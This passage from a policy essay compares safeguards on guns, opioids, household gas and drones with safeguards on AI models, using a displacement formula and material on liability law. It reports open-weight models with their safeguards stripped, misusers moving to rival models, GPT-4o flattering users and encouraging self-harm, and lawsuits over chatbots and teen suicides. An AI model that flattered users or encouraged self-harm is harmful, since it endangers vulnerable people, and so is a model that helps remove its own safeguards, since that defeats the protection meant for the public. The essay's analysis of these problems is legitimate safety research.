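A pistol's safeguard can therefore be useful if most owners can't remove it, but an open-weight model's safeguard has to withstand the most capable person who is willing to share the altered model. Casper and colleagues report that people have already produced thousands of open-weight text models with their safeguards deliberately disabled, and that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children.

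Conversion devices are an intermediate case. A design that fits the new Glocks could spread quickly, especially among people with 3D printers. But anyone who wanted to use it would still have to make or buy the device, attach it to a gun and risk being caught with it. A V Series that is only somewhat harder to convert could therefore prevent some conversions, even if the reports about adapted switches are true.

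Repair matters because developers discover some problems only after release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Hosting websites can remove a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier for casual wrongdoers, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it and pass it on.

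A closed model has these advantages only while its parameters stay secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of a model's parameters as of December 2025, but cited research suggesting AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. A thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards just as the owner of an open-weight model can, and the stolen model would probably be more powerful.

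Some researchers hope to give AI models something like a permissive action link, so that a stolen or downloaded copy would run only on approved hardware or after an authorised decryption step. Tse and colleagues call these ideas promising but note that nobody has demonstrated them on a leading model. Casper and colleagues expect hardware locks to help only in niche applications, partly because the locks need specialised secure equipment. A model that runs only with the developer's permission also loses the openness that its users value.

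For now, a developer who wants the benefits of openness can at least delay publishing a model's parameters. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recommends starting with monitored access, letting customers retrain the model on the company's own computers, and vetting defenders. The company would widen access only when the evidence supported it. Until it publishes the parameters, the developer can still withdraw or change the model if something goes wrong.

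## Do people who are blocked find another way?

Even a safeguard that nobody can remove may prevent little harm if the people it stops turn to something else. This is displacement, and a short formula shows how much of a safeguard's benefit it takes away:

net harm prevented = *B* × (1 − *s* × *h*)

Here *B* is the harm that the safeguard blocks, *s* is the share of that harm that moves to a substitute, and *h* is how harmful the substitute is compared with the original. Suppose a safeguard blocks a method that would have caused 100 deaths, and half the people it stops find another that is 40 per cent as deadly. The safeguard then prevents 80 deaths (100 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.4)). If everybody switches to something equally deadly, it prevents none. If the substitute is deadlier than the original, *s* × *h* can be greater than 1, and the safeguard then increases deaths.

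A safeguard that everyone gets around can still do a lot of good if the alternatives they turn to are much less dangerous, so *h* matters just as much as *s*. People who doubt safeguards tend to concentrate on *s*, because it is easy to believe that a determined person will find another way.

Researchers can seldom measure *s* and *h* separately, but they can often estimate the product by dividing the rise in harm from substitutes by the fall in harm from the original. The two cases with the best evidence, household gas in Britain and an opioid painkiller in the United States, had very different results.

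### Household gas

In the 1950s, British homes burned coal gas, which contained carbon monoxide. About half of all suicides in England and Wales in 1958 involved this gas. Over the next two decades, suppliers removed the carbon monoxide and switched to natural gas, which has none. They made these changes for reasons other than preventing suicide, so researchers can treat them as a natural experiment and compare deaths before and after.

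*Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviews 62 studies of restrictions on poisons in 26 countries. It reports that in England and Wales, between 1962–63 and 1970–71, the rate of suicide by gas fell from 10.4 to 1.75 per 100,000 and the overall suicide rate fell from 24.15 to 16.15.

These rates are about twice as high as they should be for the population as a whole. Greenwich Borough's medical officer of health reported 5,566 suicides in England and Wales in 1964, or about 12 per 100,000. The figures probably add the male and female rates, which were about 14.5 and 9.9 in 1963. Halving the figures gives a fall from about 5 to 1 per 100,000 for gas suicides and from about 12 to 8 for all suicides. This makes almost no difference to *s* × *h*, because it changes all the rates in the same proportion.

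Gas suicides fell by 8.65 on the review's scale and all suicides fell by 8.00, so suicides by other means must have risen by 0.65. Dividing 0.65 by 8.65 gives an *s* × *h* of about 0.08. On these figures, total suicides fell by about 92 for every 100 gas suicides the change blocked.

The results are less impressive for other years. Ministers gave the UK Parliament official counts for 1964 to 1973, and a later parliamentary answer extends them to 1974. Lester's *Controlling Crime Facilitators* gives counts for 1958 and 1977.

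| Period | Fall in gas suicides | Rise in other suicides | *s* × *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962–63 to 1970–71 | 8.65 per 100,000 | 0.65 per 100,000 | 0.08 |
| 1964 to 1973 | 1,946 a year | 275 a year | 0.14 |
| 1964 to 1974 | 2,039 a year | 438 a year | 0.21 |
| 1958 to 1977 | 2,629 a year | 1,275 a year | 0.48 |

The last three rows don't adjust for population growth, so they somewhat exaggerate the rise in other suicides. In a separate before-and-after comparison that does use rates, Lim and colleagues found that suicides by other methods rose by 28 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent in the table's top row. Some accounts, such as *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality*, go too far in saying that there was no compensating increase. But even with an *s* × *h* of 0.48, the change would have prevented about half of the deaths it blocked.

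All these estimates assume that suicides by other means would otherwise have stayed level. They might instead have increased, because unemployment rose and more people had cars and prescription medicines. True displacement would then be smaller than the table suggests. But barbiturates, a dangerous type of sedative, became less available in the same period, which could have reduced other suicides and hidden some displacement.

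In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide in household gas disappeared, and doubted that better psychiatric services or voluntary agencies could explain the fall. In some of those groups, however, suicides by other methods rose, apparently in compensation. Displacement therefore probably occurred but was far from complete. Consistent with this, gas suicides had risen rapidly after homes first got gas in the late nineteenth century, and there is no evidence that suicides by other methods fell to match.

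### Other countries and other poisons

The results outside England and Wales are mixed. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 earlier reviews and rated 12 of them critically low in quality. Its evidence on household gas comes mainly from a review by Lim and colleagues, which it rated much higher. Gas suicides fell in all 13 countries where a comparison was possible. Suicides by other means rose in eight of those countries, fell in two and did not clearly change in three.

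The Netherlands had one of the worst results. Gas suicides fell from 14.0 to 0.4 per million between 1962 and 1973, but all suicides rose from about 66 to 86 per million. Suicides by other methods therefore rose by about 34 per million, two and a half times the fall in gas suicides, so people switching from gas could hardly account for the whole increase.

Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, argued that suicide was already becoming more common in the Netherlands and Scotland, which hid the benefit of safer gas. They treated an increase in other kinds of poisoning as a sign that people were switching methods, and an increase in every method as a sign of a wider trend, but they could not rule out switching. Lester later found evidence of switching in the Netherlands, though not in Scotland.

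Lim and colleagues also compared 29 restrictions on poisons of all kinds. Suicides involving the restricted poison fell by a median of 1.18 per 100,000, while other suicides fell by a median of 0.09. Bigger falls in suicides involving the restricted poison did not go with bigger rises in other suicides, so Lim and colleagues concluded that any rises were probably coincidental. That seems too confident, because other suicides varied so much between countries, for so many reasons, that the variation could hide a fair amount of switching to other methods. Steeg and colleagues concluded that some people did switch after household gas became safer.

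Sri Lanka provides stronger evidence that restricting a poison can save lives. It had one of the world's highest suicide rates in the early 1990s, and many of the deaths involved pesticides that farming families kept at home. The government banned the most toxic pesticides in stages from 1984. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* (Knipe, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2014) reports that suicides by poisoning fell from 42 per 100,000 in 1994–96 to 11 in 2010–12. The rate for the next most common method rose from 3 to 8, but over a longer period that began in the 1970s. Even if the whole rise came from people switching from poison, *s* × *h* would be only about 0.16 (5 ÷ 31).

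Hospital records suggest that many people still poisoned themselves but survived because they used substances that were less likely to kill them. Between 2004 and 2010, admissions for poisoning rose by 41 per cent among men and 56 per cent among women, but the share of pesticide patients who died roughly halved. In the formula, *s* may have stayed high while *h* fell. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* describes a similar pattern in Samoa, where suicides rose when one pesticide was introduced and fell when it was banned, but suicide attempts did not rise and fall in the same way.

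Steeg and colleagues report that banning pesticides worked better than requiring buyers to have a licence. In the better studies of pesticide regulation since 2017, pesticide suicides fell by 28 to 61 per cent and all suicides by 7 to 45 per cent.

Barriers at bridges and cliffs are a useful comparison because the substitute for a blocked site is another site of the same kind. One analysis found that deaths fell by 86 per cent at sites with barriers but rose by 44 per cent at nearby sites without them, for a net fall of 28 per cent. These figures imply an *s* × *h* of about 0.4. Another analysis found no statistically clear increase at other sites, but its estimate was too uncertain to rule out a large one.

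### A painkiller that was harder to misuse

OxyContin is a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone that releases its dose over 12 hours. People who misused it often defeated the slow release to get the whole dose at once. In April 2010, Purdue Pharma introduced a version much harder to tamper with, and in August it stopped sending pharmacies the old one. Self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 per cent over the next four years. But over the same period, American deaths involving heroin more than tripled, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

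The timing alone does not prove that the new pill was responsible, because governments were also closing pill mills (clinics that prescribed opioids carelessly) and monitoring prescriptions more closely. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, therefore compared states, reasoning that the new pill should have had the largest effect where misuse of the old one had been most common. Before 2010, the share of people who reported misusing OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26 per cent in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island.

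Their basic model was:

deaths in a state and year = state effect + year effect + *δ* × earlier misuse in that state + error

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the year effect accounts for nationwide changes, such as a fall in the price of heroin. The model estimates a separate *δ* for each year, which is how many more deaths a state had, relative to 2009, for each extra percentage point of earlier misuse.

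Heroin death rates in states with high and low OxyContin misuse followed nearly identical paths before 2010. They diverged in 2011, the first full year without the old pill. Each percentage-point reduction in OxyContin misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. If the same relationship held across the whole country, the new pill would have caused as much as 80 per cent of the increase in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013.

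Alpert and colleagues tested other explanations. The result held when they left out Florida, which had cracked down hard on pill mills, and when they accounted for prescription monitoring. Earlier misuse of OxyContin predicted the growth in heroin deaths, but earlier misuse of painkillers in general did not, which is hard to explain if policies against all opioids were the main cause.

The new pill had no overall effect on the number of overdose deaths, so *s* × *h* was about 1. This can happen even if only a minority switch to heroin, as long as heroin is much more deadly. In an earlier survey of 153 OxyContin users, a third said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70 per cent of those had moved to heroin, which is about 23 per cent of the whole group. If that share were typical and heroin were the only substitute, heroin would have to be a little over four times as deadly as misusing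 OxyContin to cancel the benefit. This figure is only a rough illustration, because the sample was small and some people switched to other opioids.

Similarly, the economists William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power found that a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented, according to Axios' *Making opioids harder to abuse led to a spike in heroin overdoses* (2018).

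The longer-term result seems to have been worse. *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation*, from the American economics research organisation NBER, summarises later work by Powell and Pacula. They found that the new pill eventually increased total overdose deaths in places where people had misused OxyContin, which would put *s* × *h* above 1. One plausible reason is that new heroin customers helped build an illegal market that later sold fentanyl, a much stronger opioid. Alpert and colleagues had already found suggestive evidence of a relative rise in fentanyl deaths.

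Some researchers doubt that the new pill mattered so much. A 2016 review argued that heroin use was already rising before 2010. Alpert and colleagues reply that the earlier rise was slight and cannot explain why the trend changed so sharply in 2010. According to *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids*, the evidence on whether new pills and policies caused the rise in heroin use is limited and mixed. Doctors were also under pressure to prescribe fewer opioids, which may have pushed people towards heroin and fentanyl too, according to *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, a study of West Virginia.

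The comparison between states is the strongest evidence, but something else could have increased the supply of heroin in the same states at the same time, so the 80 per cent figure is less certain than the conclusion that many people switched to heroin.

### Crisis, dependence and supply

The most obvious difference between the two cases is how long the motive lasts. Suicidal crises are usually short, as Sarchiapone, Mandelli and colleagues (2011) explain in *Controlling Access to Suicide Means*, and many people have a preferred method. If that method is unavailable, the crisis may pass before they turn to another. People who are dependent on opioids feel the need again every day, and withdrawal makes waiting unpleasant.

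The available substitutes also differed. A suicidal person who could no longer use household gas might survive an attempt by another method. Heroin has similar effects to OxyContin, is often cheaper, and is more dangerous because buyers cannot be sure how strong it is. People also profit from selling heroin, so demand attracts suppliers, while nobody had a comparable reason to supply a substitute for the carbon monoxide in household gas.

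A safeguard may greatly reduce the damage done by a person with a lasting motive if the only substitutes are much less harmful. It may fail even against a brief impulse if an equally dangerous substitute is within reach.

Clarke originally studied suicide because he thought it could tell us a lot about people who want to hurt others. People usually attribute suicide to strong inner motives, so he and Mayhew expected that if removing an opportunity can prevent even suicide, it would prevent a lot of crime too.

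Lester's work on guns offers some evidence that would-be murderers who lack guns don't switch to other methods. In comparisons of American regions and of 20 countries, places where guns seemed more common generally had more gun homicides but no fewer homicides by other means. Suicides showed more signs of switching. But the measures of gun ownership were crude, such as the share of suicides that involved guns, and a high murder rate may itself lead people to buy guns. Professional crime may also be more like the opioid case than murder is, because criminals who depend on the income have a continuing reason to look for alternatives.

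### Moving to another AI model

When an AI model refuses a request, the user can often try another company's model within a minute. In August 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, found that safeguards differ widely between companies, so an attacker blocked by one company may go to another.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company's safeguard blocks 100 units of harm, but 80 per cent of it moves to a rival model that is just as useful to attackers. The safeguard then prevents only 20 units. If the rival adds the same safeguard, those attackers might have to use an older model that is only 30 per cent as useful. They would then cause 24 units of harm instead of 80, so the two safeguards together would prevent 76. A safeguard that prevents little harm when one company uses it can therefore prevent much more when others adopt it too.

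The weakest safeguard matters most when it protects a very capable model. A badly protected model with limited abilities is a poor substitute, so *h* is low. An open-weight model is a better substitute if its abilities are close to those of the best closed models, as GLM-5.3's were in a test of browser attacks. The safeguard on a closed model may then only give defenders a head start.

The opioid case also suggests how AI safeguards could backfire. Refusals may drive people to run an open-weight model privately, where the company cannot monitor them. The private model might be less capable, but *h* could still exceed 1 if attackers are much less likely to get caught. This is a reason to be careful about refusing low-risk requests, since those refusals also give some users a reason to leave.

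### Which misusers resemble which case

Some misuse of AI is impulsive. Someone angry with a former partner might want a humiliating fake image, and could lose interest if the first two services refuse. A suicidal person who asks a chatbot for dangerous information may also be in a crisis that will pass. These cases resemble the case of household gas, so even a safeguard that a patient person could get around may prevent a lot of harm. The resemblance is weaker if an unprotected service is the first result in a web search.

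A fraud gang is more like the opioid case. It needs new messages every day, it can test many models, and other criminals can make money by selling it access to one without safeguards. It can also go back to writing the messages itself. *s* is probably high for such a gang, and *h* depends on how much better the blocked model was than whatever the gang uses instead. Analysts make the same comparison when they estimate marginal risk.

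Someone determined to carry out a mass killing may have few equally deadly alternatives. Suppose that help from an AI model would have led to a biological attack with 1,000 expected deaths, and that the attacker, once blocked, always turns to a conventional attack with ten. Then *s* is 1 and *h* is 0.01, so the safeguard prevents 99 per cent of the expected deaths even though the attacker never gives up. If another model will provide the same help, however, *h* is close to 1 and the safeguard prevents very few of them. The case for making every capable model refuse is therefore much stronger for biological weapons than for scam emails, which have plenty of equally harmful substitutes.

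These comparisons are guesses about motives, and better data could test some of them. A company's count of refused requests measures neither *s* nor *h*, just as a fall in OxyContin misuse did not show what happened to overdose deaths. Researchers would need to know whether total harm fell. After a company tightens a safeguard, researchers could use the method of Alpert and colleagues and compare types of fraud, or groups of victims, that were more and less exposed to misuse of its model. If the safeguard works, losses should fall most where exposure was greatest, without an equal rise in losses from fraud that uses other tools.

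Companies could estimate *s* more directly by checking whether people whose accounts they close reappear at other companies. They would have to share information about their users, which would raise privacy problems, and they would miss anyone who moved to a private model.

Researchers can't wait for enough biological attacks to measure displacement this way. They could instead give volunteers a harmless task that requires similar skills, deny some of them the best model, and let them use anything else they can find. The difference between the two groups' progress would give a rough estimate of *h*. Repeating the test every few months would show how quickly the substitutes were catching up.

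## Will anyone make, buy and keep the safer version?

A safeguard can't prevent harm if nobody buys the product that contains it. Engineers have been building guns that recognise their owner since the 1990s, but hardly anyone has one. Some other safety features have reached nearly every customer within months, while others have disappeared in a software update. Whether customers get a safeguard and keep it depends largely on who pays for it and who benefits.

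### Reading a ring or a finger

Some of these guns require a token, such as a ring or a watch. As Greene explains, a reader in the gun typically broadcasts a radio signal, and a chip in the token sends back a code that unlocks the gun. The simplest chips need no battery and work through gloves. But the owner has to remember to wear the token, and a thief may steal it along with the gun.

Other guns read a feature of the owner's body, usually a fingerprint, and compare it with a stored list. The owner doesn't have to remember to carry a separate device, but the sensor may not work reliably if the hand is wet, dirty or gloved.

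Either lock can fail by letting the wrong person fire the gun or by stopping the right one. Gun owners worry most about the second failure, because it might happen when someone is attacking them. In a survey of more than 300 people in American law enforcement, published in 1996, respondents mentioned reliability almost three times as often as any other concern. Early prototypes justified the worry. Colt's were too fragile for serious test firing. Smith & Wesson hoped to deliver 50 but delivered only two. FN's three prototypes fired 1,500 rounds with only one mechanical problem, but the recognition system was erratic, and an unauthorised person could force the gun to fire.

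Another company, Kodiak, expected its fingerprint lock to fail only once in 10,000 times, which is hard to verify. The US Army's procedure for testing handguns calls for at least 6,000 rounds, and a lock that fails once in 10,000 times has about a 55 per cent chance of working on all 6,000 attempts (0.9999⁶⁰⁰⁰). A tester would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was no worse than Kodiak expected.

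The exact failure rate of a gun lock matters. Suppose American gun owners urgently need to fire 50,000 times a year (an invented figure). If every gun had a lock that failed once in 10,000 times, about five of those shots would fail. If the lock failed once in 100 times, about 500 would. Not all of those owners would die, but 500 failures would be a serious harm to weigh against the deaths that the locks prevented.

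### How many deaths the locks might prevent

*Unintentional and undetermined firearm related deaths*, a 2003 paper by Vernick, O'Brien and colleagues, examined 117 gun deaths in Maryland and Milwaukee from 1991 to 1998 that were accidental or whose intent was unclear. It estimated that guns that only authorised users could fire would have prevented 43 of them, or 37 per cent. According to the gun-control group Giffords, the study counted a death as preventable if there was clear evidence that the shooter was not the owner or another authorised user.

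Vernick and colleagues also considered two simpler devices. A loaded chamber indicator, which shows that a gun has a round in it, could have prevented 23 of the deaths. A magazine safety, which stops a pistol from firing without its magazine, could have prevented five. Some deaths were preventable in more than one way, so the three devices together would have prevented 52. The national projection for 2000 was 442 preventable deaths. If the proportions were the same nationally, guns that recognise their owner would account for about 365 of these (442 × 43/52).

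This assumes that every gun in the country has the lock, that the lock always works, and that owners don't authorise the person who later has the accident. The last assumption is doubtful, since one current model accepts up to 50 fingerprints and a parent might well register a teenager. Giffords presents the result as 37 per cent fewer unintentional deaths, which is a little too simple because the sample also included deaths of undetermined intent and, according to a conference abstract by Vernick and colleagues, some negligent homicides.

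Thirty-seven per cent of the 450 accidental gun deaths in 2024 would be only about 165 deaths. The larger benefit may be in preventing suicides and murders, which the estimate leaves out. Giffords reports that 70 to 90 per cent of the guns used in youth suicides, accidental shootings among children and school shootings by people under 18 come from home, relatives or friends. A lock could at least stop many of these young people from using that gun.

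### Three guns on sale

Maryland's police have to report on personalized handgun technology every year. According to the Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026), three models were on sale in the United States in June 2026, and Maryland had approved only one.

| Model | How it recognises the user | Advertised price | Position in Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
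| Biofire Smart Gun | Fingerprint and face | From $1,499 | Approved in December 2024 |
| Lodestar LNK9 | Fingerprint, PIN and Bluetooth | $994.99 | Application under review |
| Free State Firearms Sentry | Radio chip in a ring | $1,895 to $3,495 | Not submitted |

None of the three companies has disclosed its sales, and no major gunmaker has announced plans for a rival. The Board stressed that approving the Biofire pistol did not mean the pistol was safer than any other gun, and concluded that nobody had yet shown such a gun to be broadly reliable. That conclusion is a cautious reading of public documents, as the Board did no tests and knew of no new independent study since 2013.

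Some of its members also feared that the lock would make owners careless. Maryland requires people to store guns securely, but Biofire has advertised its pistol as one that can sit out in a living room. If owners give up their safes, the new lock makes them safer only if it protects better than the safe did.

Demand seems weak. Biometric Update's *Lodestar launches biometric 9mm handgun into skeptical market* cites a Johns Hopkins survey in which 79 per cent of gun owners thought dealers should offer both ordinary and personalised guns. Only 18 per cent said they were likely to buy a personalised one at the higher price, and 70 per cent doubted it would work when they needed it. Buyers will probably be unusually careful people, many of whom would otherwise have locked their guns in a safe. The first sales may therefore prevent fewer deaths per gun than Vernick and colleagues' estimate implies.

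### A law that punished the first seller

In 2002, New Jersey passed a law to make personalised handguns universal. Three years after the state found that such guns were available to buy, dealers would have to stop selling any other kind of handgun. The law offered inventors a captive market. But the first company to sell a personalised handgun might trigger the ban on selling ordinary ones in New Jersey, so gun-rights activists had a reason to fight the product as well as the law. In 2014, dealers in California and Maryland dropped plans to sell a German model, the Armatix iP1, after an outcry that included death threats against the Maryland dealer.

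New Jersey replaced the law in 2019. Dealers must now offer at least one personalised handgun within 60 days of the state approving its first model, but they can still sell ordinary ones.

The Maryland Handgun Roster Board thinks there is evidence that New Jersey's original law backfired, because the technology made little progress for years and revived at about the time of the repeal. Biofire also opposes mandates and cites New Jersey as a warning, but it has a commercial reason to do so, because it has to sell to gun owners who distrust them. The timing doesn't prove that the law held the technology back. Colt had cut back its work by about 2000, before the law existed, and iGun, a Florida company, shelved a shotgun it considered reliable because its market research found little demand. Fingerprint sensors have since become cheap and familiar from phones, which may also help explain the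 revival. The law probably made an already difficult market worse.

California's law on 3D printers may have a similar flaw. Its ban can't take effect until a standard is published, so printer manufacturers who dislike the ban have a reason not to help write it. A fixed deadline would avoid this problem, though it might arrive before the software works.

Governments can also be customers. In 2016, the Obama administration published specifications for police pistols with this kind of lock, to show manufacturers what police forces might buy. Ten years later, the only police user the Board mentions is a sheriff's office in Texas, which uses the Sentry when moving prisoners.

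### A safeguard that paid

Purdue Pharma voluntarily made OxyContin harder to tamper with. In *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*, DiMario, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied more than 80 internal documents from 1996 to 2010 that lawsuits had made public. They concluded that Purdue was mainly trying to protect its sales from cheaper copies.

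In late 2003, OxyContin brought in about 80 per cent of Purdue's $2 billion in annual sales. In January 2004, a court ruled that Purdue could not enforce several of its patents on the drug. The consulting firm McKinsey advised the company to cut back most of its research but saw promise in a tamper-resistant OxyContin, whose American sales it expected to peak at about $2.9 billion. A year later, a McKinsey consultant pointed out that other companies could still copy the old pill unless the regulator required every version of the drug to resist tampering.

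Purdue won its appeal in 2006, and work on the new pill slowed. The work picked up again as regulators began to demand more from opioid manufacturers, and Purdue launched the pill in 2010. In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration decided not to approve copies of the original, which gave Purdue the protection that McKinsey had thought the new pill would lack.

Events in Canada fit the same explanation. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* (Eisenkraft Klein, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Purdue waited until 2012, when its Canadian patent was expiring, to replace the old pill there. Six companies then began making copies of the old version. According to DiMario and colleagues, Purdue lobbied for a law requiring tamper resistance, which would have restored its advantage. The government proposed such a rule in 2015 and abandoned it the next year.

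DiMario and colleagues acknowledge that the archive is incomplete and that documents cannot rule out other motives. Still, the way the work slowed and revived is hard to explain if preventing misuse was the main aim.

A commercial motive does not make a safeguard worse, and it can spread one very quickly. Because Purdue had withdrawn the old OxyContin pill, the new one accounted for 99 per cent of OxyContin prescriptions filled at American pharmacies by December 2011. Smart guns have spread far less. But Purdue could profit from the new pill whether or not it saved lives, and a company in this position has little reason to find out what the people it blocks will turn to instead. The comparison between states found no overall fall in overdose deaths.

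### Drones that no longer refuse

A company can also withdraw a safeguard from products that people already own. In 2013, the Chinese company DJI, the world's largest maker of drones, introduced software that stopped its drones from entering restricted areas such as those around airports and prisons. On 13 January 2025, DJI (2025) replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings based on official maps, so a pilot can now ignore the warning and fly on. It had begun the same change in Europe a year earlier.

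DroneXL (2025) reports DJI's reasons. No regulator had required the blocks. About half of America's urban areas lie in controlled airspace, so someone inspecting a roof often needed permission from the aviation authority and then from DJI, which employed staff around the clock to handle the requests. Rescuers looking for a missing child could not wait for approval, although DJI knew of no case in which a delay had led to a death. *Drony DJI z nową funkcją w Europie. Współpraca z EASA* (benchmark.pl) reports that DJI's map of Europe did not match the official ones, so its drones sometimes would not take off where flying was legal. As with AI models, wrongful refusals gave customers a reason to resent the safeguard.

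Some people suspected that DJI had another motive for the change. Moore notes in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that it came ten days after the US government took a step towards banning DJI's drones. DJI denied any connection, and the earlier change in Europe supports the denial.

The United States now relies more on finding and punishing offenders. Most drones have to broadcast an identification signal, which helps the police trace the pilot, but the smallest recreational drones are exempt. The aviation regulator, the FAA, can fine a pilot up to $75,000 for each violation, and since 2026 its policy has required legal action when a drone endangers the public. But the FAA reported fines for only 18 operations that took place between 2023 and 2025. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reported that DJI's former head of policy criticized the company's decision.

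DJI's current head of policy, Adam Welsh, defended replacing the blocks with warnings by saying that the blocks were "never going to stop a bad actor". That is a weak defence, because DJI had introduced them to prevent honest mistakes, which a block prevents more reliably than a warning. The collision between a drone and a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles that January is weak evidence for either side, because it happened five days before the change and Moore thinks the aircraft was probably outside the restricted zone anyway.

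DJI could have kept the blocks, corrected the map and given rescuers an instant override. It had little reason to pay for this when the law did not require it and its customers complained. An AI company that runs its own model could loosen a voluntary safeguard just as quickly, for every customer at once.

### Making the manufacturer pay

When a safeguard protects people other than the buyer, the market may provide too little of it. Suppose a safety feature costs $50 and, without it, one unit in 10,000 causes a $1 million injury to a bystander. The feature prevents an average of $100 of harm per unit, so it is worth having, but the buyer may not want to spend $50 to protect a stranger. If the manufacturer has to compensate victims, it has a reason to include the feature, because leaving it out would cost an average of $100 per unit.

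American states use various tests to decide whether a design is defective. Many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk at an acceptable cost. Others ask whether the product is more dangerous than an ordinary customer would expect. A manufacturer usually has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. Car designs, for example, have to allow for crashes because crashes are foreseeable. It is harder to hold a manufacturer liable when someone uses its product to commit a crime, because a court may decide that the criminal alone caused the harm.

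Chicago and other cities had been suing gunmakers over the costs of gun crime, and the industry's supporters feared that one successful case could ruin it. In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most lawsuits against gunmakers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. The Congressional Research Service cites a study that found the Act increased the production and sale of handguns, which suggests that the threat of lawsuits had been affecting the industry.

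The Act still allows claims about defective designs, but not if a deliberate criminal act caused the shot. Everytown Law's *VII. Product Defect Exception*, a guide for lawyers who sue the industry, describes three cases, including one that Pennsylvania's highest court decided in 2025, in which a teenager thought a pistol was unloaded, apparently because someone had removed the magazine. The teenager pointed it at another person and pulled the trigger. Magazine safeties are meant to prevent such shootings, but the courts held that the victims could not sue over the design because the teenager had committed a criminal act, even without meaning to fire. But a California court let a police officer pursue a claim against Glock after his three-year-old son fired the officer's pistol, because a child that young cannot commit a crime.

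Gunmakers have a strong legal reason to prevent a pistol from firing when dropped, but a much weaker one to stop a teenager or a thief from using it.

Mexico tried to use another exception, for companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns. It accused American manufacturers of supplying guns that they knew would reach drug cartels, and of designing and marketing some to appeal to cartel members. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* in June 2025 that the Act barred the case, because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the companies helped dealers break the law. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* stresses that the ruling leaves some room for other claims. Glock's redesign, which followed lawsuits from several cities and states, suggests that legal pressure can still influence a gunmaker.

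### Defective software

The European Union is moving in the opposite direction. Its new product liability directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must take reasonably foreseeable use into account, and a manufacturer can be liable for defects that its own updates introduce. In technically very complex cases, a court can presume that the product was defective unless the company shows otherwise.

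Under the directive, someone else's contribution to the harm also does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The American gun statute, by contrast, can treat a criminal's act as the only cause. A European victim would still have to show that the product was defective, so a company would not automatically be liable whenever a criminal used its model.

In the United States, families have made similar claims about chatbots. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, alleging that the design of its chatbots made them dangerous to children. In May 2025, a federal judge let claims about the app's design proceed, treating the app as a product for those claims. The parties settled in early 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

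The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to depend on it and continued conversations that it should have ended. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued, among other things, that he had misused the product in breach of its terms. But misuse excuses a company from liability only if it was hard to foresee, and it is easy to foresee that some distressed teenagers will confide in a chatbot. It is much harder to know whether a different design would have saved him.

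After the lawsuits began, OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s that November. Bad publicity and pressure from politicians may have mattered as much as the lawsuits, but being sued gives a company a clear reason to make such changes.

### Who can afford to be liable

Jeremy Howard objects that holding developers responsible for what people do with a general-purpose model would leave such models to large companies. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay lawyers and absorb an occasional loss. A university or small company that publishes its model's parameters might be ruined by something a stranger did with a copy, so its safest choice would be to publish nothing.

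A design-defect test is less demanding than that, because a developer is liable only if it left out a reasonable safeguard. A pen maker would not be liable for a forged cheque, and a developer could use the same defence for a model that wrote a scam email, since no reasonable safeguard would have prevented either. Leaving detailed information about biological weapons in the training data would be harder to defend, because filtering it out seems to be cheap and to do little harm to legitimate users. The European directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which should protect many hobbyists and academics.

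Howard's objection still has some force for small businesses, because defending a lawsuit can ruin them even if they win. Legislators could reduce this risk by protecting developers who follow a published safety standard. But large companies might then write a standard that only they can afford to meet.

Liability also cannot cost a company of any size more than the company is worth. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives a company worth $1 billion no more reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster than a $1 billion one. Compulsory insurance would help if an insurer could estimate the risk and had the money to pay, but there might be no such insurer for the worst disasters.

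## Where AI resembles weapons and tools, and where it does not

An insurer asked to cover AI disasters has few past cases to learn from, so it has to reason from more familiar ones, such as chemical explosions or nuclear accidents. Legislators and judges do the same, and the comparison they choose can affect what the law requires.

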